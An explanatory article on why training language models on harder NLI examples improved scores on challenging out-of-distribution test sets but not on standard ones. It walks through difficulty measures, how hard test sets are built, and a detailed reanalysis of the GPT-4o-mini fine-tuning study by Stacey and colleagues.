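# Why training on harder examples can improve results on challenging distribution shifts but not on standard ones

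## Distribution shift, difficulty and the ways of choosing harder training data

When test data comes from new sources, training a model on harder examples sometimes raises its accuracy on difficult data but barely changes its accuracy on ordinary data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, by training it further on 10,000 examples of a reading task. Replacing 15% of those examples with ones the model was unsure about raised accuracy by 0.94 percentage points on a group of hard test sets and 0.11 points on a group of easier ones, averaged over 20 training runs.

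Several quite different stories would fit a gap like that. Telling them apart takes some care with two words, "shift" and "hard".

### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers usually test a model by training it on most of a collection of examples and holding back the rest as an in-distribution test set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different source than the training data, and the difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) uses P₀ for the process that generates the training data and defines a shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P₀(X), or of correct answers, P₀(Y). Researchers care about OOD accuracy because a system in everyday use keeps receiving inputs that nobody collected in advance.

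Much of the evidence on hard training data comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017) used answers from about 1,000 people to place 180 such pairs on a scale of difficulty. The pairs came from SNLI, a large Stanford corpus used to train many NLI models. An easy pair, at −2.74, has the premise "A little girl eating a sucker" and the hypothesis "A child eating candy", which is plainly entailed. A harder pair, at 0.51, has the premise "People were watching the tournament in the stadium" and the hypothesis "The people are sitting outside on the grass". The official label is contradiction, but some stadiums have lawn seating, so a careful reader could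 defend "neutral". The pair is hard partly because its label is open to dispute, and any search for hard examples runs into the same problem.

A model trained on SNLI faces a distribution shift when it is tested on MultiNLI, which covers ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. MultiNLI counts as a standard shift here because nobody filtered it to make it hard for models, and ordinary models do fairly well on it. In a challenging shift, someone has built, filtered or sorted the test data so that models do badly.

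### Ways to call an example hard

In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of work on training data, Wu (2026) found no generally accepted definition of difficulty but usefully distinguished it from complexity. Complexity is a fixed property of the example, such as its length or number of reasoning steps, while difficulty depends on the model attempting the example and changes as the model improves.

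Some measures of difficulty rely on human judgment, such as the school grade an exam question is meant for or an expert's rating of it as easy, medium or hard. When several annotators have labelled the same example, the spread of their answers shows how contestable it is. Other measures use length instead, counting the words in the question, the characters in the answer or the steps in the worked solution, on the theory that a longer solution means a harder problem.

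Other measures of difficulty use a model. The crudest approach is to run a trained model on labelled examples and keep those it gets wrong, or rank all the examples by loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right label. One can also ask a language model to rate each example's difficulty from 1 to 10, as Stacey and colleagues did in one of their experiments.

Uncertainty sampling, the method behind the figures at the start, uses entropy instead. Entropy measures how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are:

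H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Suppose a model gives the three NLI labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 0.11. With 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 it is about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. The formula takes no account of which label is right. An example that the model gets wrong with great confidence therefore has a high loss and a low entropy, and quite possibly a mistaken label too. So the two rules pick different data: in the experiments of Stacey and colleagues, selection by error and selection by entropy had only a third of their examples in common.

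Other measures use the model's behaviour during training. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swayamdipta and colleagues, records the probability that the model gives to each example's correct label over successive passes through the training data. The mean of that probability is the model's confidence on the example, and the standard deviation is its variability. Examples with high, steady confidence are easy to learn, those with high variability are ambiguous, and those with consistently low confidence are hard to learn. The method requires access to the model during training, which companies that sell fine-tuning as an online service do not offer.

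All of these model-based scores can inherit the quirks of a single model. Item response theory (IRT), long used for school and university tests, avoids this by estimating question difficulty and test-taker ability together, from a record of which questions each test-taker answered correctly. Lalor and colleagues used people as the test-takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models, with results from a public leaderboard for more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks. When the difficulty estimates were refitted on a random quarter of the models, the new ranking of questions matched the old one almost perfectly. The estimates also carry over to models outside the pool, since two newer Qwen3 models did steadily worse as the estimated difficulty rose.

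### The measures disagree

These difficulty scores mostly don't agree, even roughly. Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT scores with human-based measures by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Most of the values lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of solution steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither measure was consistent across datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

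Some questions are much harder or easier for models than their grade level suggests. The hardest tenth of one benchmark includes a third-grade science question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving, which two models of about 70 billion parameters got wrong. The easiest tenth includes an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams. Mislabelled questions are not the main cause. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest tenth of GSM8K by hand and found five mislabelled questions, under 4% of that group.

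Still, people and models partly agree on what is hard. The MATH problems in that comparison all came from the top level of the benchmark's difficulty scale, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on making mathematics problems harder for models, found moderate agreement, with a rank correlation of about −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and model accuracy (negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises). On NLI, Lalor and colleagues found that neural networks were more likely to label a pair correctly if people found it easy. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), a follow-up by Lalor and others, describes one exception, an SNLI pair that was the easiest of all for one network and among the hardest for people.

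Part of the confusion comes from treating different human signals of difficulty as interchangeable. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, tracked 3,647 SNLI pairs through the training of three language models. Sentence length, word rarity, readability and other properties of the text together explained less than 10% of the variation in how difficult the pairs were for the models. Disagreement among the human annotators, however, correlated with the models' confidence and loss. On SNLI, then, people's attempts at the task are a better guide to what a model will find difficult than the surface properties of the text. That would fit the agreement in Lalor's data, which also came from people attempting the task, but it doesn't explain why expert ratings performed poorly in Kordi's data.

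Long problems, problems that experts rate as advanced, and problems that a particular model gets wrong may overlap little, so anyone comparing two studies of "hard" training data has to check how each one measured difficulty.

### How researchers make hard test sets

Test data can also be selected for difficulty. Adversarial filtering does this by keeping examples that a model gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used it to build ImageNet-A, a hard test set to accompany ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They discarded a picture if the classifier labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited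 how often any one mistake could appear, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, and chose clear pictures by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, 81,413 pictures fell to 8,925 after the classifier step, 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 after selection by hand. The finished set has 7,500 pictures. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, labelled about 2% of them correctly, compared with around 90% for people.

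Text datasets also have hard subsets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Nie and colleagues, describes a test set called SNLI-Hard, which keeps the SNLI pairs that a model gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. Such a model cannot compare the two texts, so its correct answers come from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset but not in general. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses the cues themselves to define difficulty, counting a pair as hard when the telltale words in its hypothesis all point to a wrong label.

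Nie and colleagues built their test set, usually known as ANLI, through adversarial data collection, in which people write new examples while trying to fool a model that answers them live. The collection took three rounds. *FTFT* (2023), a paper on more efficient and robust fine-tuning, describes ANLI as aimed at the weaknesses of models trained on MultiNLI.

The easiest method is to sort existing data by how well a baseline model does on them. Stacey and colleagues sorted whole test sets, calling them Challenge-OOD if their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% and Standard-OOD otherwise. *How Hard is this Test Set?* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2024) sorts single examples within a test set, using behaviour during training to label each one easy, ambiguous or hard.

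### Hard and far are different properties

A hard test set is sometimes far from the training data, but examples can also be hard for other reasons. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) divides hard examples into three types: mislabelled, out-of-distribution and atypical. Only the out-of-distribution type is defined by coming from a different distribution than the training data.

The SNLI-trained baseline of Stacey and colleagues shows that difficulty does not always increase with distribution shift. On SNLI's own test set, it scored 97.47% on the easy examples and 67.98% on the hard ones, as sorted by Cosma and colleagues. It scored 86.93% on the part of MultiNLI used for comparison, which comes from other sources. The sorting selected the hard SNLI examples for low scores, but they come from the same source as the easy ones. Difficulty also varies within INLI, a dataset that includes implied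 entailments and is all equally foreign to SNLI. The baseline scored 61.42% on the implied entailments and 80.21% on the rest, which puts the two parts on opposite sides of the 70% line.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tested two automatic detectors of unfamiliar text on challenge sets, and both did poorly on most of them. In some cases this was because the shift was small, so the examples looked much like the training data even though they were hard for models.

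ImageNet-A is both difficult and far from ImageNet's distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues measured its distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the image features of two collections. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. ImageNet-A's images passed a filter for difficulty and came from different websites than ImageNet's, so a low score could reflect either change.

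Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, worked out a way to separate the two. Take a model that trains on domain A and scores 90 there, but only 75 on domains B and C. It seems to have lost 15 points to each shift. Now suppose that the same model, trained on B, would score 80 on B and, trained on C, would score 70 on C. Domain B is harder than A, and the model trained on A falls 5 points short of what training on B would have given. Domain C is harder again, and there the outsider beats the native by 5 points, so it is odd to speak of a failure of robustness at all. In general,

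source drop = target drop + in-domain difference.

The source drop is how far the model's score on the target domain falls below its score on the source domain (15 in both cases). The target drop is how far that target score falls below the score of a model trained on the target domain (5 for B, −5 for C). The in-domain difference is how much lower scores are on the target than on the source when each domain has its own trained model (10 for B, 20 for C).

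Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 shifts between natural domains and found that a harder target domain often accounts for a large source drop. They also concluded that challenge sets tend to overstate how fragile models are. Their method needs labelled training data from the target domain, which many challenging test sets lack.

Without that extra data, a gain on a hard and distant test set is ambiguous in much the same way as a drop. Four explanations are candidates for the pattern in which harder training data help only there:

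- The model has unlearned shortcuts, because hard examples are often those in which a shortcut points to the wrong label.
- The training data now match the test data in difficulty, and the match helps on hard tests without making the model more robust in general.
- The match is narrower than difficulty, as when training and test examples share a type of reasoning or target the blind spots of the same model.
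- The pattern comes from measurement, since the same improvement in a model can add more percentage points to a score near 60% than to one near 90%.

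## The fine-tuning study that reported gains only on challenging test sets

The gap of 0.94 points against 0.11 comes from a study of how much a company that buys fine-tuning as an online service could gain by changing only its training examples. Such a company just uploads a file of examples, while most of the older remedies for shortcuts require access to the model or its training. Stacey and colleagues posted the first version of the study in May 2025 as *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*. The revised version came out in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

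### Swapping 1,500 examples out of 10,000

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 of SNLI's roughly 550,000 pairs to get a baseline. From a second batch of 10,000 SNLI pairs, they selected 500 hard pairs for each of the three labels and used these 1,500 to replace 1,500 random pairs with the same labels in the training file. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o-mini on the new file. The file size and label mix stayed the same, so a change in the results should come from the choice of pairs. They also kept the OOD test sets out of every decision about settings, which many earlier studies of NLI robustness did not do. By their estimate, a fine-tuning run costs about $5.

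Stacey and colleagues tried four ways of getting hard pairs. Uncertainty sampling uses the entropy of the baseline's predictions, and difficulty score sampling uses ratings that GPT-4o-mini gives before any fine-tuning. Misclassified sampling takes candidates that the baseline gets wrong, an idea adapted from older methods that retrain a model on its own mistakes. Hypothesis concatenation builds pairs instead of searching for them, by joining three hypotheses that SNLI pairs with the same premise. The combined hypothesis is labelled a contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, neutral if none is a contradiction but at least one is neutral, and an entailment if all three are entailments. As a control, they also swapped in random candidates.

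Many hard examples in SNLI turn out to be mislabelled. The team read 50 of the pairs each method picked, scored their difficulty from 1 to 10 and checked the labels. Ordinary SNLI pairs averaged 3.84 for difficulty, and the reader thought 4% of them were mislabelled. The figures were 4.44 and 16% for difficulty score sampling, 5.26 and 24% for uncertainty sampling, and 5.92 and 54% for misclassified sampling. These are one researcher's judgments on a task where careful readers disagree, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the differences are large. At those rates, the 1,500 pairs that uncertainty sampling adds would contain about 360 wrong labels, compared with about 60 in the pairs they replace.

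### The test sets and the 70% line

Three of the six test sets in the Challenge-OOD group are the rounds of ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model. In the first round, according to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), the model was BERT-Large trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The later rounds used RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family. One second-round premise gives a film director's birthday as 23 May, and the hypothesis says she was born in the winter. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) lists 1,000 test items in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third, so one percentage point is only ten or twelve items.

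Stacey and colleagues made the fourth set, COPA-NLI, from an existing test of common-sense reasoning about causes and effects. For example, the premise might be that an item came in bubble wrap, and the hypothesis that "It was fragile" is a more likely cause than "It was small". The label is either entailment or non-entailment. Each example appears a second time with the two options swapped and the label flipped, so a model that always predicts the same label scores exactly 50%.

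The fifth set, INLI-I, comes from a dataset that Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Entailed Between the Lines* to cover what a text implies without stating. For example, if neighbours whisper as a woman throws an empty chip bag onto her overgrown lawn, a reader can infer that they dislike the state of her property. INLI-I holds only these implied entailments, so "entailment" is always the right answer, and the score measures how often a model accepts an implication. When Havaldar and colleagues trained a large T5 model on SNLI, it recognised 94% of explicit entailments but only 50% of implied ones. The remaining set is WANLI. A language model wrote its pairs in imitation of challenging MultiNLI examples, and people checked them.

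The Standard-OOD group has both parts of MultiNLI, the fact-checking set FEVER-NLI, a set of school science questions called SciTail, and INLI-NLI, which is the rest of the INLI data.

The 70% line between the groups is a convenience and doesn't fall at the most natural break in the scores. In five runs, the baseline scored between 55.38% and 65.98% on the six challenging sets, 71.21% on FEVER-NLI, 72.55% on SciTail, 80.21% on INLI-NLI and about 87% on MultiNLI. A line at 75% would fall in the gap of nearly eight points between SciTail and INLI-NLI. It would fit the scores at least as well, and it would move FEVER-NLI and SciTail into the challenging group.

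Which test sets count as standard or challenging also depends on the model. DeBERTa-large, an older and smaller model, trained on all of SNLI, scored 79.52% on Standard-OOD, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 79.63%. On Challenge-OOD, it scored 48.42% and GPT-4o-mini scored 59.62%. Part of the reason must be that ANLI's writers targeted models like DeBERTa. RoBERTa-large, which is closely related to the model targeted in ANLI's second and third rounds, scored 29% and 28% on those rounds, worse than random guessing among three labels.

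### What happened to the averages

Each figure in this table is an average over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Replacement examples | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Random | 59.51 | 79.16 |
| Misclassified | 59.39 | 78.62 |
| Hypothesis concatenation | 60.77 | 78.93 |
| Difficulty score | 60.46 | 79.92 |
| Uncertainty | 61.07 | 80.28 |

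Random replacement should have no effect, but it lowered the Standard-OOD average by 0.47 points, mainly because of a three-point drop on SciTail. So a difference of half a point between two five-run averages may well be noise.

Misclassified sampling found the examples that the team rated hardest, but it did worst, unsurprisingly given that more than half of its sampled labels were apparently wrong. It may also have had too few examples to choose from. A baseline that is about 92.5% accurate makes only about 750 mistakes in a pool of 10,000, half of the 1,500 examples the method was supposed to supply.

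Uncertainty sampling did best, with gains of 1.45 points on Challenge-OOD and 0.65 on Standard-OOD. Five runs were too few to establish statistical significance, so Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with the baseline over 20 runs. Uncertainty sampling then raised the Challenge-OOD score by 0.94 points, from 59.57% to 60.51%, which was significant at the 5% level. The Standard-OOD score rose by 0.11 points, from 79.80% to 79.91%, which was not significant. Both gains were smaller than before, but the contrast was sharper because the Standard-OOD gain had almost disappeared.

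Stacey and colleagues tried keeping the uncertain examples but dropping those that the baseline got wrong, since the bad labels are probably concentrated there. This did worse on Challenge-OOD and slightly better on Standard-OOD than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They presume that the remaining examples were less complex. So the uncertain examples that the baseline gets wrong seem to provide some of the benefit on hard tests, even if some are mislabelled. In another variant, they removed the examples with the lowest entropy instead of random ones. This made little difference, so the choice of which hard examples to add matters more than the choice of which examples to remove.

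### One test set carries each average

Averages over five or six test sets can hide variation between them, so the table below shows the difference in score on each set, calculated by subtracting rows in Stacey and colleagues' results. The right-hand columns show a second experiment, in which they trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI.

| Test set | SNLI-trained baseline, 20 runs | Change with uncertainty sampling | MultiNLI-trained baseline, 5 runs | Change with uncertainty sampling |
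|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 66.10 | +0.80 | 68.72 | +2.08 |
| ANLI round 2 | 58.70 | −0.03 | 56.56 | +2.12 |
| ANLI round 3 | 55.09 | +0.49 | 52.58 | +1.95 |
| COPA-NLI | 56.45 | +4.44 | 50.08 | −0.06 |
| INLI-I | 60.38 | −0.13 | 47.10 | +2.38 |
| WANLI | 60.73 | +0.02 | 65.54 | +0.03 |
| Challenge-OOD average | 59.57 | +0.94 | 56.76 | +1.42 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 86.90 | +0.66 | – | – |
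| MultiNLI, mismatched | 87.25 | +0.46 | – | – |
| SNLI, development | – | – | 91.81 | −0.38 |
| SNLI, test | – | – | 91.38 | −0.28 |
| FEVER-NLI | 70.98 | +0.13 | 73.18 | +0.27 |
| SciTail | 73.32 | −1.17 | 85.58 | −0.06 |
| INLI-NLI | 80.56 | +0.45 | 86.05 | +0.48 |
| Standard-OOD average | 79.80 | +0.11 | 85.60 | +0.01 |

With SNLI as the training data, COPA-NLI supplies about four fifths of the Challenge-OOD gain, and the other five sets gain about 0.23 points on average. SciTail lowers the Standard-OOD average, and the other four sets gain about 0.43 points on average. If both are excluded, the pattern reverses and the standard sets gain more than the challenging ones. Stacey and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it isn't a fair test by itself, because it excludes the best result from one group and the worst from the other.

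A fairer test is to move the dividing line from 70% to 75%, which puts FEVER-NLI and SciTail in the challenging group. The gains over 20 runs are then nearly equal, at about 0.57 points on the challenging sets and 0.52 on the standard ones. Stacey and colleagues checked two other groupings with their five-run results, one with FEVER-NLI among the challenging sets and one with INLI-I among the standard ones. Uncertainty sampling still gained more on the challenging group both times. But they didn't move SciTail or COPA-NLI in either check, and the placement of those two sets determines whether the challenging group gains more.

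The average gain of 4.44 points on COPA-NLI is probably real. Scores there vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for the baseline and 5.5 with uncertainty sampling, but the gain over 20 runs is more than three times its rough standard error. The loss on SciTail is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be chance. The MultiNLI gains are smaller than COPA-NLI's but nearly as well supported, because scores there vary by only about half a point between runs. If these estimates are right, training on uncertain SNLI examples brings a small improvement on MultiNLI, an ordinary test, a large one on COPA-NLI, an unusual test, and little detectable change elsewhere.

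All four selection methods raised the COPA-NLI score in the five-run comparison: uncertainty sampling by 7.48 points, misclassified sampling by 6.74, hypothesis concatenation by 6.64 and difficulty score sampling by 2.64. Random replacement changed it by 0.28. Nearly all of hypothesis concatenation's Challenge-OOD gain came from this set. Hard SNLI examples therefore seem to help on COPA-NLI, even when half their labels are wrong. One possible explanation is difficulty matching. Another is that fine-tuning on clear-cut photo captions may leave the model giving the same answer whenever it sees an unfamiliar kind of sentence, and almost any unusual training data might change that. The baseline score is 56%, barely above the 50% that comes from giving every pair the same answer. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the individual predictions might be.

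### Training on MultiNLI instead

The second experiment is the best evidence for the pattern. With MultiNLI as the training data, uncertainty sampling added about two points on every round of ANLI and 2.38 on INLI-I, while the Standard-OOD average changed by 0.01. This result does not depend on COPA-NLI or SciTail, and it depends little on where the line between challenging and standard sets is drawn. With the line at 75%, the challenging sets gained about 1.25 points and the standard ones lost 0.06.

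The gains are uncertain because they come from only five runs, and those in the SNLI experiment shrank when the number of runs increased from five to 20. A two-point gain on ANLI is about 65 more correct answers out of 3,200. The INLI-I gain is even less certain, since scores on that set had a standard deviation of more than four points in the SNLI runs. The ANLI gains look more reliable because the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 1.6 points and scores improved on all three rounds.

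If the gains hold up, difficulty matching would explain them by saying that hard training examples help simply because they resemble hard test examples in difficulty. This explanation has trouble with WANLI, where accuracy barely changed in either experiment. WANLI's creators started from MultiNLI examples on which a model's predictions had wavered during training, and had a language model generate similar ones. Few test sets should more closely resemble the examples that uncertainty sampling selects from MultiNLI. The baseline scores 65.54% on WANLI, which leaves plenty of room to improve. WANLI should therefore be one of the first sets to benefit, but the gain was 0.03 points.

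A narrower explanation fits better, at least at first sight. Havaldar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell implied from explicit entailments and ran it on the entailments in four popular datasets. It marked 15.66% of ANLI's entailments as implied, but only 5.48% of WANLI's and 3.68% of MultiNLI's. The share in ANLI rose with each harder round. They also found that a model trained on ANLI recognised 71% of the implied entailments in INLI, against 53% for one trained on MultiNLI. So the sets that gained in the MultiNLI experiment, ANLI and INLI-I, both test implied entailment, which is less common in WANLI. Perhaps uncertainty sampling picks out MultiNLI's few implied entailments and the model learns to label them as entailments.

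However, implied entailments are too rare in ANLI to explain most of the gain. Entailments make up about a third of its questions, and implied entailments only about 5%. If accuracy on those rose by 2.4 points, as it did on INLI-I, the total ANLI score would rise by roughly 0.1 points, not two. Most of the gain may instead come from correcting blind spots that MultiNLI-trained models share, since ANLI's writers were looking for exactly those and the uncertain examples are ones such a model has trouble with. This is a guess about 1,500 examples whose reasoning nobody has categorised.

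The gain on INLI-I doesn't seem to come mainly from the model answering "entailment" more often in general, though that would also raise the score. It would probably have lowered the score on INLI-NLI, which includes neutral and contradictory hypotheses for the same kind of text, but that score rose by 0.48.

### More hard examples and harder test questions

Stacey and colleagues also increased the number of replacements from 1,500 to 4,500 of the 10,000 training examples, again choosing by uncertainty. The gain over the baseline fell to 0.59 points on Challenge-OOD but rose to 1.68 on Standard-OOD, well beyond the half-point change from random replacement. If the benefit depended on training examples being about as hard as the test examples, a larger share of hard training examples should have shifted it further towards the hard tests.

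This is close to the opposite of the pattern that the study is known for, and it came from the same method with one setting changed. Stacey and colleagues focus on the fall in Challenge-OOD and suggest that challenging examples can become over-represented. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why ordinary test sets did so well. Selecting 4,500 examples would take nearly half of a 10,000-example pool, so many of them must be ones about which the baseline was only mildly unsure. The larger selection would then be less uncertain on average and have a smaller proportion of bad labels. A mild preference for uncertain examples may suit ordinary tests. Still, predicting which test sets will improve requires knowing how many examples were added as well as which method was used.

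A finer comparison is possible inside MultiNLI, where Cosma and colleagues had sorted the matched test questions into hard, ambiguous and easy. All three groups come from the same sources, which keeps distance from the training data roughly constant while difficulty varies. Uncertainty sampling on SNLI raised accuracy from 59.27% to 61.01% on the hard questions, from 80.90% to 82.31% on the ambiguous ones, and from 91.89% to 92.99% on the easy ones. The gains are therefore 1.74, 1.41 and 1.10 points. (The published text puts the largest gain on the ambiguous questions, but the scores printed beside it put it on the hard ones.)

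The gains rose slightly with difficulty, as the pattern predicts, but the easy questions gained as well. Compared with the baseline, errors fell by about 4% on hard questions and 14% on easy ones, so the order reverses when gains are measured as a share of errors. On SNLI's own test set, the three gains were between 0.22 and 0.36 points, and the hard questions gained least.

The other methods gave less consistent results. Difficulty score sampling gained 2.03 points on the hard MultiNLI questions and 0.60 on the easy ones, which seems to fit the idea that harder training examples help more on harder test questions. But hypothesis concatenation, which is designed to create harder examples, lost 0.97 points on the hard questions.

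Stacey and colleagues also tried uncertainty sampling on mathematics, fine-tuning on 10,000 word problems and testing on seven other sets, several from competitions. Average accuracy rose from 19.11% to 19.26% when they replaced 15% of the training examples, and to 19.86% when they replaced half. Nearly half of the larger gain came from one competition set, AMC23, where replacing 15% had lowered accuracy. The baseline scored below 40% on all seven sets, so there is no standard group to compare with the challenging one. Unlike in NLI, replacing more examples went with a larger gain on hard tests.

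### Simple synthetic data and the mirror image

The same study reports what looks like the reverse effect. Instead of hard SNLI pairs, Stacey and colleagues added pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written or labelled, again up to 15% of the training data. For one kind, GPT-4o-mini labelled text in MultiNLI's genres that an older GPT-3 model had generated. For the others, it wrote new pairs across 51 settings, including railways, Shakespeare plays and pub conversations. The premises were either one sentence long ("short and simple") or four ("long and simple"). For the "long and complex" version, they also told the model to write hypotheses that draw on several parts of the premise. To remove bad labels, they had the model label each pair eight times and kept only those with eight matching answers.

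| Synthetic data | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| MultiNLI genres | 58.90 | 83.20 |
| Short and simple | 58.81 | 83.29 |
| Long and simple | 58.43 | 82.46 |
| Long and complex | 60.87 | 82.24 |

The short, simple pairs scored 3.40 for difficulty, lower than ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on them raised Standard-OOD by 3.66 points and lowered Challenge-OOD by 0.81. With both easy and hard data, the gains came on tests of similar difficulty, which makes difficulty matching look like a very natural explanation.

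The fall on the challenging test sets is due to one of them, INLI-I, where scores dropped by 9.40 points with short and simple data. Scores rose by 3.49 points on WANLI and 2.90 on the first round of ANLI, and fell by 1.95 on the third round. When Stacey and colleagues regrouped the test sets and counted INLI-I as standard, the simple data improved scores by 0.91 points on the challenging sets and 1.49 on the standard ones.

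Scores on INLI-I and SciTail seem to depend on how strictly a model judges entailment. Stacey and colleagues point out that SNLI's labels allow "The boy has one head" to follow from a premise that doesn't mention heads, whereas SciTail's labels don't always treat water as an example of matter. A stricter model would do better on SciTail and worse on INLI-I, where rejecting an implication is always wrong. Simple synthetic data raised the SciTail score by 9.12 points and lowered the INLI-I score by almost the same amount. Switching the training data from SNLI to MultiNLI moved both scores in the same directions. Because SciTail is above the 70% line and INLI-I is below it, greater strictness raises the average on standard sets and lowers it on challenging ones, even if the difficulty of the training data has no effect.

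The results on the MultiNLI questions sorted by Cosma and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that easier training data helps most on easier questions. The short and simple data, the easiest training data in the study, raised accuracy on the hard questions by 5.15 points, the largest gain there of any method. It raised accuracy on the easy questions by 1.19 points and lowered it on the ambiguous ones by 3.35. Stacey and colleagues call the improvement on hard questions surprising, and it is surprising if training data helps most on questions of similar difficulty.

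The long and complex data raised both averages, by 1.25 and 2.61 points. All of the Challenge-OOD gain came from ANLI, whose three rounds each rose by 2 to 3.5 points. Complexity was not enough by itself, since training on the same kind of data without the eight-vote check gave 58.61% on Challenge-OOD, which is below the baseline. Most of the difference was again on INLI-I.

Stacey and colleagues repeated the synthetic data experiments on Cohere's Command R and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They could not repeat uncertainty sampling because neither service returned the probabilities it needs, so the main result for hard examples comes from GPT-4o-mini alone. Complex synthetic data helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on both Standard-OOD and Challenge-OOD, but it helped Command R only on Standard-OOD. In the May 2025 version of the results, Command R lost 1.36 points on Challenge-OOD with complex data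 and 3.03 with simple data, while Gemini gained 1.63 with complex data and 3.94 with simple data. If there were a general rule matching easy data to easy tests, the results should not vary this much between models.

Variety is a more promising explanation for the Standard-OOD gains. SNLI's premises are all photo captions, so pairs about legal contracts and submarines add subjects and styles that it lacks. MultiNLI is already varied, and when Stacey and colleagues trained on it, adding short and simple data did not improve Standard-OOD results. Adding long and complex data improved Challenge-OOD by 1.56 points and Standard-OOD by 0.26. Uncertainty sampling gave nearly the same pattern in the MultiNLI experiment. Once the training data cover enough kinds of text, models may have little left to gain on ordinary tests, and any remaining improvement would be on challenging ones.

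### The loss that came before the gain

All of these comparisons start from a model that fine-tuning had already made worse on unfamiliar data. With a few worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.75% on Challenge-OOD and 83.03% on Standard-OOD. Fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs raised its SNLI score by 7.45 points, to 92.47%, but lowered its Challenge-OOD score to 59.62% and its Standard-OOD score to 79.63%. A larger SNLI sample raised the SNLI score further but did not make the model more robust.

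In the 20-run figures, uncertainty sampling therefore recovers less than a fifth of the loss from fine-tuning on the Challenge-OOD average, and about a thirtieth of the loss on Standard-OOD. None of the selection methods or synthetic datasets returned GPT-4o-mini's Challenge-OOD average to its level before fine-tuning, though two of the simpler kinds of synthetic data raised its Standard-OOD score slightly above the original.

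Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini did not rely mainly on SNLI's shortcuts. It learned them from the 10,000 examples, along with SNLI's conventions about what counts as entailment, which changes what "unlearning a shortcut" could mean here. Replacing some of the typical examples with doubtful or mislabelled ones may teach the model something useful about hard cases, or may just make what it learns from SNLI less consistent, so that it keeps more of its original behaviour. If the second explanation is right, the replacement should tend to help most on the test sets where fine-tuning hurt performance most, whether or not they are hard. Someone who cares mainly about unfamiliar text, and can accept about 85% on SNLI, would have done better not to fine-tune the model.

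## Filtering and reweighting experiments aimed at shortcuts

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried to keep language and image models from learning shortcuts by removing or reweighting training examples. Their reasoning is still the best argument that hard examples make a model more robust. If a shortcut gives the right answer on most of the training data, a model can do well in training without learning much else. Removing the examples that the shortcut solves, or giving more weight to those it gets wrong, forces the model to learn another way to reach the answer. This should improve results on hard test sets, where the shortcut fails. Ordinary test sets often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that relies on it already does well there and has little to gain.

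### Word overlap as a shortcut

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can correctly predict entailment from who paid whom, or just from the fact that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it has the same words but no longer entails the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap gets it wrong.

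The pairs come from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which also searched MultiNLI's training data for this kind of overlap. It found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as with "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those with another shortcut about negation. That leaves 128 pairs, out of about 393,000, from which the model could learn that word order matters.

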